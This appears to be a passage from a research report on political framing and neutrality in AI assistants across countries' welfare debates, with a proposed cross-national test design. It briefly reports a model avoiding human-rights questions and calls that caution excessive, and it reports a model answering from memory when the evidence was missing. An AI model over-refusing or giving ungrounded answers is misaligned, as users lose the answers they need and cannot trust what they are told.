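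The closest test of unintended framing is *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), a study of historical summaries by Shu, Karell and colleagues. In the study, 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 over the representation of minorities in university teaching. The summaries came either from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote one version with no political instructions, one with a liberal framing and one with a conservative framing. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

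| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The summary written without political instructions had half the effect of the deliberately liberal one. Because the Wikipedia baseline has a framing of its own, this result shows that the summary and the Wikipedia text left readers with slightly different opinions, but not which text was slanted. Shu and colleagues tested only two events and measured opinions right after people read the texts.

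Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of framing on a budget decision in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They had 336 Americans rate their preferred level of military spending from 1 to 8 before and after discussing it with one of three chatbots. Ratings fell by 0.44 with the chatbot that favoured cuts and by 0.25 with the neutral one, and rose by 0.18 with the one that favoured increases. The researchers attribute this to framing alone, but they instructed the two chatbots that took a side to "persuasively convince" the user and to appeal to the same value, fiscal conservatism. The two differed in the conclusion they argued for, so this is another persuasion experiment.

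Wise and colleagues also report that arguments against a person's values could backfire, but their evidence is weak because it rests on a difference of three people. After talking to the chatbot that favoured cuts, 12 of 35 conservatives wanted more military spending, compared with 9 of 35 after talking to the neutral one.

A model can also influence people through the words it suggests. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an assistant suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' attitudes moved towards it. The issues included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The assistant did not argue with participants,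 but the researchers slanted its suggestions on purpose, so the experiments do not quite test unintended framing.

### Why a foreign frame needs its own experiment

None of these experiments compared the effects of a domestic framing of a benefit with those of an imported one. Those on incomes and social spending come from the United States and cover basic income, the welfare line in the mayor's budget and the minimum wage. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports the minimum-wage experiment, in which a chatbot argued against raising the federal minimum from $7.25 to $15 an hour. An earlier British study with nearly 77,000 people included tax policy among more than 700 topics, but there too the researchers instructed the models to persuade.

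An imported frame would probably change users' views less than the large effects of open persuasion suggest. Those effects come from models that argued for one conclusion throughout a conversation and made dozens of claims in its favour. An assistant that describes the Danish debate in American terms may present both American sides fairly and push the user towards neither. A Dane may also find talk of "big government" irrelevant and ignore it.

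The small covert effect could instead understate the influence of a foreign frame. In that experiment, the assistant had to wait for a chance to mention basic income, whereas a foreign frame appears when the user asks about benefits and shapes the whole answer. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. Participants whose assistant was instructed to present social media favourably ended up 0.17 standard deviations more positive about it than those who got a balanced account, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The effect was about five times the covert effect on basic income, though the topic was different and the model was again trying to persuade.

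There is some reason to expect an imported frame to affect users' views on welfare in particular. In Aarøe and Petersen's study, a short description of a claimant was enough to make Danes and Americans judge him alike. If an assistant describes the unemployed to a Danish user in terms that suggest idleness, it may supply the detail that determines the user's judgement. But the experiment used explicit descriptions, and an assistant's hints may have a much weaker effect.

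Measuring only the average shift in support could also miss the main effect. Suppose an assistant presents Sweden's child allowance as a contest between government and the market. Left-wing readers might become more attached to the allowance and right-wing readers more hostile to it. The average would stay the same while a policy that both sides had accepted became more divisive. Or a German reader might support the public pension as strongly as before, but now because it helps poor pensioners rather than because people have paid for it. That reader might more readily accept cuts for well-off pensioners. To detect such changes, researchers would have to ask people for their reasons and report the results separately for each political side.

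If an imported frame had the same effect as GPT-4o's uninstructed history summaries, 0.14 standard deviations, a simple experiment comparing two versions would need about 800 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Testing whether the effect differs between left-wing and right-wing readers would take considerably more people.

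## What neutrality could mean across policy traditions

Calling a frame imported assumes that some other way of presenting the debate would have been fairer to the user. At least five standards could define "fairer". An assistant could treat opposing requests equally, keep its own opinions and slant out of its answers, balance its answers around the parties in the user's country, or describe positions from several policy traditions. It could also drop any claim to neutrality and state its viewpoint or scope. The same answer can meet one of these standards and fail another.

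Developers built their published tests of equal treatment and slant around American politics. The results measure general political fairness and show very little about how a model frames a welfare debate in another country.

### Why complete neutrality is out of reach

The American philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of neutrality, which *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) applies to AI. A procedure is neutral if it does not rely on contested values, an aim is neutral if nobody intends to favour one view, and an effect is neutral if no view gains or loses followers. Rawls thought neutrality of effect impossible, because institutions such as schools inevitably make some outlooks more common. An assistant has the same difficulty, since an accurate description of Sweden's child allowance may win support for it among readers who had never heard of such a policy.

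In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) add that a position halfway between left and right is itself political, and that silence helps whichever side is already stronger. They still think the effort is worthwhile because, in the words of the philosopher Joseph Raz, neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They list eight ways of getting closer to it, each with a drawback. Refusing to answer is easy to understand and avoids taking a side, but it leaves the user without an answer. Presenting every reasonable view is fair, but it makes answers long and may give weak claims more credit than they deserve.

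Even if neutrality is a matter of degree, measuring it requires a reference point. The midpoint between the American parties on redistribution and welfare differs from the midpoint between the Swedish parties.

### One question in three countries

The question "Should child benefit be universal or means-tested?" means different things in Sweden, the United States and Brazil.

| | Sweden | United States | Brazil |
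|---|---|---|---|
| Main payment | Child allowance | Child Tax Credit | Bolsa Família |
| Who gets it | All parents of children under 16 | Mainly parents with earnings, up to a high income limit | Families with a very low income per person |
| Who gets little or nothing | No one because of income | The poorest parents and the richest | Many informal workers with incomes just above the limit |
| A typical dispute | Whether extra money should go to everyone or to poorer families through the housing allowance | Whether parents without earnings should get the full credit | How much to pay, on what conditions, and whom the programme misses |

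In Sweden, means-testing child benefit would take it away from some parents who have it now. In the United States, the main programme, the child tax credit, doesn't fit either "universal" or "means-tested" well. It gives the least to parents with the lowest earnings, which is the opposite of what a means test normally does. Brazil pays Bolsa Família to poor families and a small contributory allowance to low-paid employees in formal jobs, and gives better-off taxpayers a deduction for each child. A universal benefit there would mainly help the informal workers who qualify for none of these.

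### Equal treatment of opposing requests

*Even-handedness* means giving opposing political requests equal depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Its great advantage is that nobody has to decide which side is right. If an assistant writes three careful paragraphs for one party's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's, it has treated the second party unfairly, whatever the merits of the policies.

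Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of this standard that uses *paired prompts*, two matching requests from opposing political sides. The test had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, across nine types of task, including essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each pair of answers was even-handed, whether the answers acknowledged the other side, and whether the tested model refused.

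| Model | Even-handedness (%) | System prompt during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | None |
| Grok 4 | 96 | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89 | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | Its own |

The top four models' scores are too close to rank. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness, so GPT-5 might have scored differently inside ChatGPT. All six models are more than a year old.

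When GPT-5 graded the same answers, it agreed with Claude on 92 per cent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another on 85 per cent. This makes it less likely that Claude favoured its own answers. But the two models could agree because they learned the same American idea of a balanced argument, and comparing them with each other would not reveal that.

Anthropic states that the test focused on current American politics and that it did not assess other countries. Extending it would be harder than translating the prompts, because someone has to choose the two sides. With *n* parties, the number of possible pairs is

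*n*(*n* − 1) / 2.

Anthropic's test has one pair for each combination of topic and task, which is enough to compare two parties. Comparing every pair among five parties would take ten times as many, or 13,500, and comparing the eight Swedish parties in Bruinsma and colleagues' study would take 28 times as many, or 37,800. Many of these pairs would be pointless, since several parties often agree.

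Testing only neighbouring parties would save work but could miss a bias. Suppose a grader scores a model's essays for three parties at 9, 8 and 7 out of 10 and treats scores one point apart as equal. The first and second essays would pass as a pair, and so would the second and third, but the first and third would fail.

Pairing positions would be more sensible than pairing parties. On child benefit, a Swedish test might compare requests to raise the allowance for everyone, to spend the money on the housing allowance instead, and to stop paying the richest parents. These positions make only three pairs, but someone who knows Swedish politics still has to choose which positions to test, as the editors of voting advice applications already do.

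The same request produces weaker tests in the other two countries. An American test that set a Democratic case for paying all parents against a Republican case for rewarding work would misrepresent the Republican senator Mitt Romney, who in 2021 proposed a monthly payment for nearly all children, including those whose parents had no job. In Brazil's 2022 election, Lula and Bolsonaro both promised to keep the minimum payment to poor families at 600 reais a month, so a test that paired their two camps' positions would show no disagreement about it.

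Even well-chosen pairs do not test framing. A model could write two equally good essays about the Swedish allowance, one on big government and the other on personal responsibility, and get full marks. Anthropic also wants Claude to pass the *ideological Turing test*, which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. If Swedish Christian Democrats did not recognise their views in an essay on their family policy, the essay would fail this test, however carefully the model had written the opposing one. Equal treatment is still a useful minimum, because no tradition would call an assistant neutral if it argued well for one party and badly for another.

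### No opinion or slant from the model

An assistant serves supporters of every party, and its opinions reach far more people than a neighbour's. This is a good reason for it not to share its views. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) treats objectivity as the default and divides bias into five axes. The examples below apply these axes to child benefit.

| Axis | What an answer might do wrong |
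|---|---|
| User invalidation | Put the word "fair" in scare quotes after a user calls the means test fair |
| User escalation | Answer an angry question about rich parents with even angrier language |
| Personal political expression | State that the model itself prefers a universal benefit |
| Asymmetric coverage | Give the case for universal payments and leave out the case for targeting |
| Political refusal | Decline to discuss the subject without a good reason |

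OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, which was also one of the models tested, graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models showed the most bias, with o3 scoring 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Answers were least objective on the charged liberal questions.

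The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show any political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the overall rate can be low even if bias is common in political responses. For example, if one response in a thousand concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01 per cent would mean that one in ten political responses was biased.

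OpenAI says early results indicate that the main axes of bias "are consistent across regions", but it gives no figures. The claim is plausible for most of the axes, since a grader can detect a refusal or a personal opinion in any country. It holds less clearly for asymmetric coverage, because detecting that an answer omits a legitimate viewpoint requires knowledge of which viewpoints are legitimate in that country. An answer on the American credit that never mentions parents without earnings omits the central dispute, but the same omission matters little in an answer about Sweden. The axes could therefore be the same everywhere while the grader applies an American list of viewpoints.

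Vetto, a company with its own neutrality benchmark, tests models with a scenario about Brazil's 2026 election in which a simulated user presses the model to support a candidate or an economic direction. The model gets credit for declining cleanly and for giving a principled reason. A model could do both and still explain Bolsa Família through American arguments about welfare dependency.

An answer can have a slant without containing an opinion. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. If the model replies only that the current share is 30 per cent, the user may take this as approval of the figure. Similarly, a plain description of existing child benefits makes universal payment look normal in Sweden and odd in the United States. The slant may also change with the language. Amayuelas and colleagues found that a model's neutral writing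 shifts with the prompt language, and the widest gap they measured was between Arabic and Japanese on the topic of democracy.

A defender of this standard can concede all of this and still ask for restraint. An assistant that never volunteers an opinion puts less pressure on the user than one that does, and Raz's point about degrees applies here. But restraint does not determine which arguments the assistant should present, so the assistant needs another standard for that.

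### Balance around the user's national parties

An assistant could take those arguments from the parties the user can vote for. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to state this precisely. It defines an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The set of all reasonable answers to a question *x* is its *Overton window*, *W*(*x*). Political scientists use the same term for the range of ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time.

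The definition leaves open which population counts. If *c* is the user's country, balance around the national spectrum means presenting the answers in

*W*(*x*, *c*),

and the window for Sweden differs from the one for the United States. Sorensen and colleagues would describe this as a form of *steerable pluralism*, in which a model faithfully reflects a perspective or group that someone specifies. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the alignment of models with particular cultures a popular use of it.

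A balanced answer has to present the range of opinion within a single conversation. Copying the distribution of national opinion across conversations would be a mistake. Under what Sorensen and colleagues call *distributional pluralism*, a model gives each answer as often as people in the population do. If 70 per cent of Swedes wanted to keep an allowance universal, the model would argue for that in about seven conversations out of ten and against it in the rest. This is useful for simulating a survey, but each user would hear only one side.

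This standard also conflicts with another kind of fairness. Fisher and colleagues use the term *uniform neutrality* for giving all users much the same answer regardless of who or where they are. Since the same stance on benefits can be centrist in Sweden and left-wing in America, an assistant cannot be both uniform and balanced in each country. OpenAI (2025) asked for "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations" in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. That wording allows different answers, as long as the assistant uses the same method to select each country's positions.

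For a Swedish user, the answer would start from the country's child allowance and explain why some parties would rather raise it for all families and others would rather help the poorest. For an American, it would give the case for paying the child tax credit to parents without earnings, the case for tying it to work, and the disagreement among Republicans. Users in both countries would get arguments that their own politicians make about an existing programme.

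The standard's main weakness is that it can neglect ideas that are part of a country's policy debate but that no major candidate has yet campaigned on. In Brazil, the 2022 presidential candidates competed over a means-tested payment, so an answer based on their positions would barely mention a universal one. Yet in 2019 researchers at Ipea, a government research institute, had proposed merging several existing payments and tax deductions into a universal child benefit.

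An assistant could reasonably treat the political parties' positions as a minimum and add those of trade unions, employers, researchers and the people affected. It would then have to decide how much space to give each position. Broadcasters have long faced the same problem. In Britain, they must give parties due weight during elections, taking account of their past and current support, and small parties still get some coverage. Nobody seems to have tested a similar rule in an AI assistant.

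### A fair account of several traditions

A national debate can overlook good arguments. Few American politicians make the Scandinavian argument that paying child benefits to rich parents as well as poor ones may help the poor, but an American user might want to hear it. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the assistant would present reasonable answers from several countries' Overton windows, not just from the user's own.

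Developers can train models to write in this way. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used one model to summarise the combined output of others that represented different communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to offer several perspectives on its own. Neither method settles which traditions to include, so a model trained on American examples might produce five perspectives that all belong to the American debate.

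Researchers could check whether the account of each view is fair by asking the people who hold it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes a standard called *maximum equal approval*. People on each side say whether an answer includes a fair account of their view, and the most neutral answer is the one with the highest approval from its least satisfied side.

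Suppose that three groups of Brazilians judge two answers about child benefit, with the following approval rates.

| Group | Answer A (%) | Answer B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a universal benefit | 80 | 60 |
| Wants to keep Bolsa Família as it is | 75 | 65 |
| Wants lower payments and more jobs | 30 | 55 |
| Lowest approval | 30 | 55 |

Answer B wins because its lowest satisfaction rate, 55 per cent, is higher than A's. If the researchers had not surveyed the third group, A would have won, with a lowest rate of 75 per cent against B's 60. As with paired prompts, the method can identify a clear winner only after someone has decided who the sides are. It also measures satisfaction rather than accuracy, so a group might approve of an answer that repeats a factual error its members believe.

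One objection to including several traditions is that answers would become long and confusing. A Swede who wants to know what Sweden's parties think does not need a description of five welfare states. Including them could also reintroduce framing import in the name of balance. If every answer about the Swedish allowance ended with an American argument for smaller government, users might mistake a foreign position for an important Swedish one.

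A selective version of the standard avoids most of this. The assistant would include a foreign position only if it helps with the question, and would say where it comes from. An American user could learn from Sweden how a universal payment works in practice, and a Swede could learn from the American credit what happens to the poorest children when a benefit depends on earnings. A Brazilian could learn from Sweden too, but the answer would have to add that Swedish authorities have reliable records of nearly everyone's income and could easily run a means test. In Brazil, much informal income is never recorded, which strengthens the case against relying on a means test.

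### Stating a viewpoint or scope

The remaining option is to disclose an answer's political leaning. A think tank can publish a useful report on child benefit without being neutral, if readers know who wrote it. Fisher and colleagues describe adding a note about bias to individual answers. For whole systems, they propose a *political nutrition label* that would list a model's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic and social issues. Because a model's biases differ between regions, they recommend separate labels for different countries and languages.

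A scope statement for an answer about child benefit could be a single sentence. A Swedish user might read "This compares the positions of the parties in the Riksdag", and a Brazilian user "This covers federal programmes and leaves out state and city benefits". An American user might be told that the answer relies mainly on economists who study child poverty, which is closer to stating a viewpoint. Scope is easier to describe accurately than political bias, because readers can check which parties or programmes an answer covers. A model would have to detect its own bias before describing it, and Fisher and colleagues warn that self-analysis could make the bias worse.

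Disclosure also does not remove a model's influence. Fisher and colleagues point to evidence that a slanted model can still sway people who know about its slant. A developer could use disclosure as an excuse to stop improving the answer. A statement of scope therefore works best as an addition to the other standards.

### What companies and governments require

In October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, reorganised around five underlying values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), approaching questions objectively remains a strong default. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one merely because it thinks they would like to hear it. OpenAI also expanded its guidance on using context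 and added a default about following relevant social norms.

Newsroom America's summary mentions no rule about which country's debate an objective answer should reflect. The new guidance could support a national standard, because a user's country is part of the context. An assistant can use an inference that a user lives in Sweden to choose the range of views it presents, without using an inference that she votes for the Left Party to pick a side. But the default on social norms could be read too broadly, leading a model to present only the views that are respectable in a country. That would narrow the debate that objectivity is supposed to open up.

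Anthropic's published guidance mixes general principles with American categories. It asks Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones, which would discourage calling Sweden's allowance "welfare". One character trait Anthropic has used in training is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. In Sweden, where the Liberals are a centre-right party that has governed with the Moderates, avoiding both labels would not make an answer balanced. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with the Claude constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Either approach could accommodate other countries. A rule could require the assistant to cover the national parties, while a model trained to be fair would have to infer that fairness requires this.

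American pressure on the companies has been strong. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* that President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as a threat to reliable AI. It also lets suppliers meet part of its requirements by disclosing documents such as system prompts and evaluations, so it bans slant but gives suppliers the option of stating a viewpoint.

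The order covers federal purchasing and sets no standard for how models should discuss other countries' politics. It may still affect users abroad, because a company that sells one model worldwide has a much stronger commercial reason to test it against the American government's idea of bias than against Brazil's.

The European Union's AI Act has no general requirement of political neutrality, though it classes systems intended to influence elections as high-risk. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and therefore to take a political side. On some subjects, a developer operating in both the United States and China could not satisfy both governments with the same answers.

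### When the national range leaves people out

A country's parties may agree on a policy because the people it harms have little political power. In 1935 the United States created its public pension and excluded farm and domestic workers, which left out about two-thirds of Black workers. Congress passed the law with large majorities in both parties. An assistant that balanced its answers between those parties would have presented the exclusion as uncontroversial. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People objected to it in Congress, so an assistant that also considered the affected groups could have found the opposing view within the same country.

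This suggests a modest correction to the national standard. The assistant should ask who would gain or lose from a policy and include their position even if no party represents them. For child benefit, these people could be recent immigrants who do not yet qualify, or families without the documents to apply. Maximum equal approval could help because it counts a small group's approval as much as a large one's, but only if researchers treat the small group as a side.

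Fisher and colleagues used human rights to limit the range of views a model should present. They turned statements from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions and decided that a model should answer these directly, without balancing opposing views. When they tested several models, GPT-4o answered directly 64.6 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several perspectives in 68.8 per cent of cases and avoided the question in 16.7 per cent.

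Claude's caution looks excessive for a question about slavery or torture. Welfare is harder, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also includes rights to social security and an adequate standard of living. Many Europeans would regard these as settled, but the United States has never ratified the treaty that makes them binding. A model that treated every article as beyond dispute would take one tradition's side on whether the state owes people an income. A workable principle might be that everyone's interests count equally, which rules out excluding people because of their race but leaves open how generous a benefit should be.

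### When censorship produces the consensus

Where a government punishes dissent, political parties and opinion polls don't show what people would say freely. In China, people can usually publicly discuss whether the childcare subsidy of 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three is enough, but they cannot form an independent trade union to campaign for better pensions. An assistant that took its range of views from Chinese newspapers would cover the permitted part of the debate and might not mention that the rest was missing.

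Companies can reproduce such limits even outside the country concerned. Barmettler cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's Bard refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19 per cent of those asked in English. People who write in Russian therefore get less information on a political subject than people who write in English, even though each refusal may look neutral on its own.

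Where a government restricts public debate on welfare, the assistant should draw on exiles, independent researchers and sources in other countries, and should tell the user about the restriction. Critics could call this imposing a foreign standard, and they would have a point if the assistant then presented the American range of opinion as the uncensored truth. But the alternative is to let a government decide which of its citizens' views the assistant reports. The assistant can report those views without endorsing them. The practical obstacle is that a company operating in China has to follow Chinese law or leave.

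### A user who wants foreign ideas

An assistant could also keep too closely to the debate in the user's own country. If a Brazilian asks how a Swedish-style allowance would work in Brazil, an answer confined to what Brazilian parties currently propose would not answer her question. Countries regularly borrow social policies from one another. In 2007, for instance, New York City began a trial of cash payments for poor families, modelled on a Mexican programme.

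OpenAI's published principles support giving such users what they ask for. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* endorses AI that lets people explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions". The 2026 Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An assistant would be doing this if it replaced the Brazilian's question with a more conventional one.

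Importing another country's framing is a problem because the user does not know it is happening. Someone who asks for the Swedish argument, or for the best American case against universal benefits, has chosen the foreign frame, so the assistant can argue it as strongly as a Swede or an American would while pointing out which conditions differ at home. For a Brazilian user, these include the cost of paying every family, the existing payments a new allowance might replace, and the many parents who work informally.

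Cases are harder when the user shows only a vague interest in change. A Swede who writes "Isn't there a better way to support families?" may want the opposition's proposals or ideas from anywhere in the world. The assistant could start with the Swedish debate, add one foreign example and say where it comes from, and let her decide which to pursue.

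## How to test assistants across countries

Some of the audits discussed so far record which country's institutions a model assumes, others compare its opinions with those of political parties, and others change the prompt language. None measures whether an answer about one country's benefits relies on arguments from another country. The design proposed below is meant to measure this, but nobody has run it. The numbers in its worked examples are invented unless a source is named.

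### Separating country from language

To separate the effect of language from the effect of country, the test would include questions about German benefits in both languages and questions about American benefits in both languages.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Stated country | None, United States, Britain, Germany, Sweden, Brazil |
| Prompt language | English, German, Swedish, Portuguese |
| Issue | Six that every country debates, plus two local ones for each country |
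| Task | Explain the debate, compare the options, write a speech for a given position |
| Wording | 30 versions of each request |

Comparing Swedish and English prompts that both name Sweden shows the effect of language. Comparing English prompts that name Sweden with ones that name Germany shows the effect of country. Prompts that name no country show which country the model assumes by default.

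The six shared issues would produce 6 × 4 × 6 × 3 × 30 = 12,960 answers per model. The ten local issues would add 1,800, with each issue asked in English and one other language and only about the country concerned. Generating this many answers is manageable, since Amayuelas and colleagues produced about 74,000 passages from 11 models, and most of the cost would be in grading.

### Choosing issues

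The shared issues could be unemployment benefit, public pensions, support for families, health care funding, minimum income and the top rate of income tax. Using the same issues makes countries comparable but favours what they have in common. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) point out in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, that translating a test based on American civics does not make it relevant to German civil servants.

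An assistant could do well on the issues shared across countries and still offer little on national ones, so local editors should add issues from their own country's politics. In Sweden, one might be whether companies should be able to profit from running publicly funded schools. In Germany, it might be whether civil servants should pay into the statutory pension, and in Brazil, how to bring informal workers into the pension system.

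Editors from several countries should also help write the shared questions. The European Social Survey, which asks the same questions in many countries, writes its source questionnaire in British English. British assumptions could enter at that point, and even a perfect translation would preserve them. *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines* (Dorer, 2022) says that developing questions properly matters more for comparison than translating them well. Before finalising that round's questions, the survey's designers interviewed people in Austria, Hungary and Britain about how they understood them, and had translators try out drafts to expose problems.

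### Translating as a team

The survey's translation procedure has five steps: translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. At least two translators work into their mother tongue, and they should live in the target country. Ideally, each translates every question independently. A reviewer who knows both translation and questionnaire design then discusses the versions with them, and an adjudicator settles any remaining disagreements. The team tests the result on local people and records its decisions. The University of Michigan's guidelines for cross-cultural surveys recommend the same approach.

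A translator working alone may not notice that they have used a regional expression or read a word in their own way. Dorer adds that survey questions often need spoken rather than written language. The same is true of prompts, since few users would ask a chatbot about "the adequacy of income-replacement provision".

A common shortcut for checking a translation is *back-translation*, in which someone translates the text back into the original language and compares the result with the original. Bad translations can pass this test. "Welfare" becomes *välfärd* in Swedish and comes back as "welfare", although the Swedish word covers schools and hospitals. Good translations can also fail it, because they may come back as synonyms. Amayuelas and colleagues had two programs back-translate 225 short stance expressions, such as translations of "supporting". Only 70 of the 450 results matched the original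 English, while 129 matched a synonym on the researchers' own list.

Machine translation can also introduce political bias. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) had models translate European Parliament speeches between 21 languages. The models translated speeches from the larger parties of left and right better than those from outsider parties. If testers relied on such translations, an outsider party's argument for a benefit cut might reach the assistant in a weaker form than a larger party's argument against it.

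Testers also need a rule for choosing languages. The European Social Survey's *Translation* guidance requires a version in every language that at least 5 per cent of a country's population use as a first language. By that standard, a full American test would include Spanish, which would also show how assistants answer questions about American benefits asked in a language other than English.

### Putting reviewers on the same scale

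Some qualities, such as how fully an answer covers a debate, can't be counted, so local reviewers would have to judge them. A score of 3 out of 5 from a German reviewer may not mean the same as a 3 from a Brazilian. Survey researchers know this problem well. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* gives the example of an economy that seems moderate to a Yemeni but destitute to a Kuwaiti.

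King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed *anchoring vignettes* as a solution. These are short descriptions of imaginary people. In one set, five people lack clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win. Moses cannot vote and "suffers in silence". Respondents rate their own influence over the government, then rate each of the five on the same scale. Alison's situation is the same whoever reads about it, so respondents who rate her differently are probably using the scale differently. Researchers can then compare people by where they place themselves among the vignettes instead of by their raw scores.

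The vignettes for testing assistants could be three fixed answers about a benefit in a fictional country. Answer A presents one side, answer B presents two sides with little explanation, and answer C presents every main position with its reasons. A German and a Brazilian, for example, could each rate these three answers and then rate an assistant's answer about their own country.

| Reviewer | A | B | C | Assistant's answer |
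|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Brazilian | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Both reviewers gave the assistant a 3, but the German reviewer placed its answer between B and C, while the Brazilian reviewer placed it between A and B. The assistant therefore covered the German debate better.

The method relies on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people apply the same standards to the vignettes as to the thing they are judging. A reviewer who judges answers about her own country more strictly than the vignettes would violate it. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands a vignette the same way. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* found encouraging evidence for response consistency but substantial violations of vignette equivalence between countries and between socioeconomic groups.

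Vignettes would work especially badly for judging whether an answer is politically moderate. A Swede and an American may understand a defence of universal benefits in the same way and still disagree about whether it is moderate, because opinion in their countries differs. Correcting for that disagreement would remove the difference between policy traditions that the test is meant to preserve. It is safer to use vignettes only for judging completeness, clarity and tone.

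### Five separate scores

Each answer would receive five scores. The examples concern a question about unemployment insurance in Germany.

| Outcome | What graders check | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct institutions | Whether the answer describes the right country's programmes | It describes insurance run by individual states |
| Frames used | Which problems, causes, moral judgements and remedies appear | It discusses little except incentives to work |
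| Range of national positions | How many positions on a local list appear with their reasons | It omits the case for longer payments to older workers |
| Equal treatment | Whether matching requests from opposing sides get equally good answers | One speech cites evidence and the other only slogans |
| Factual accuracy | Whether the statements are correct | It says every worker can claim for 24 months |

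An answer can describe the right programme but get its rules wrong, so testers should score the choice of institutions separately from accuracy. They should also publish the list of positions, which depends on the standard of neutrality they adopt. Two or more local experts from different political sides should draw up the list and check that the prompts sound natural and that the answers use terms people in the country would use.

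Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, show why a single overall score would be misleading. They gave three models short passages containing parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, then asked what each party thought about an issue. In some versions they removed the relevant passage, made it vague, or added one that contradicted it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same overall score for Germany, 91.8 and 91.3 per cent, but different weaknesses. When the relevant passage was missing, GPT-5.4 consistently declined to state a position, while Claude often said the evidence was missing and then answered from memory. Claude's scores varied less across the kinds of evidence.

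Their grading method would suit the proposed test. Judge models answer factual yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it expresses doubt, and fixed rules then turn the answers into a pass or fail. Doubt counts as a failure when the evidence is clear but not when it is vague. In a framing test, judge models could similarly check whether a response mentions incentives to work, and the local profile would determine whether it does so too often.

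Peters and colleagues also found that models softened parties' language, which matters because strong language is often part of a frame. GPT-5.4 softened it most, and the effect was especially uneven for the far-right AfD and the Left party. The effect weakened somewhat in German when the researchers replaced party names with neutral labels, so the model was probably responding partly to which party was speaking. However, another model had rewritten the parties' statements before the test and made them more intense. This may have exaggerated the softening, so a framing test should keep the original wording.

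Dalerci and colleagues came closer to testing the range of national positions by asking 39 models how German parties had answered the Wahl-O-Mat in four federal elections. The test covered 4,788 positions from 64 parties, and the best models were right 67.1 per cent of the time. An assistant that does not know the parties' positions cannot describe their debate. Most of these parties are small, though, and the models would probably do better on the main ones.

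### A framing-import index

To measure import, graders would divide each answer into arguments and assign each to a frame. The share of arguments in each frame is the answer's *frame profile*. Graders would build a local profile and an American one in the same way, using texts from each country's own debate.

The distance between two profiles *p* and *q* is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares:

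*D*(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|.

It is 0 when the profiles are identical and 1 when they have no frames in common. The *framing-import index* is then

*I* = *D*(answer, local) − *D*(answer, US).

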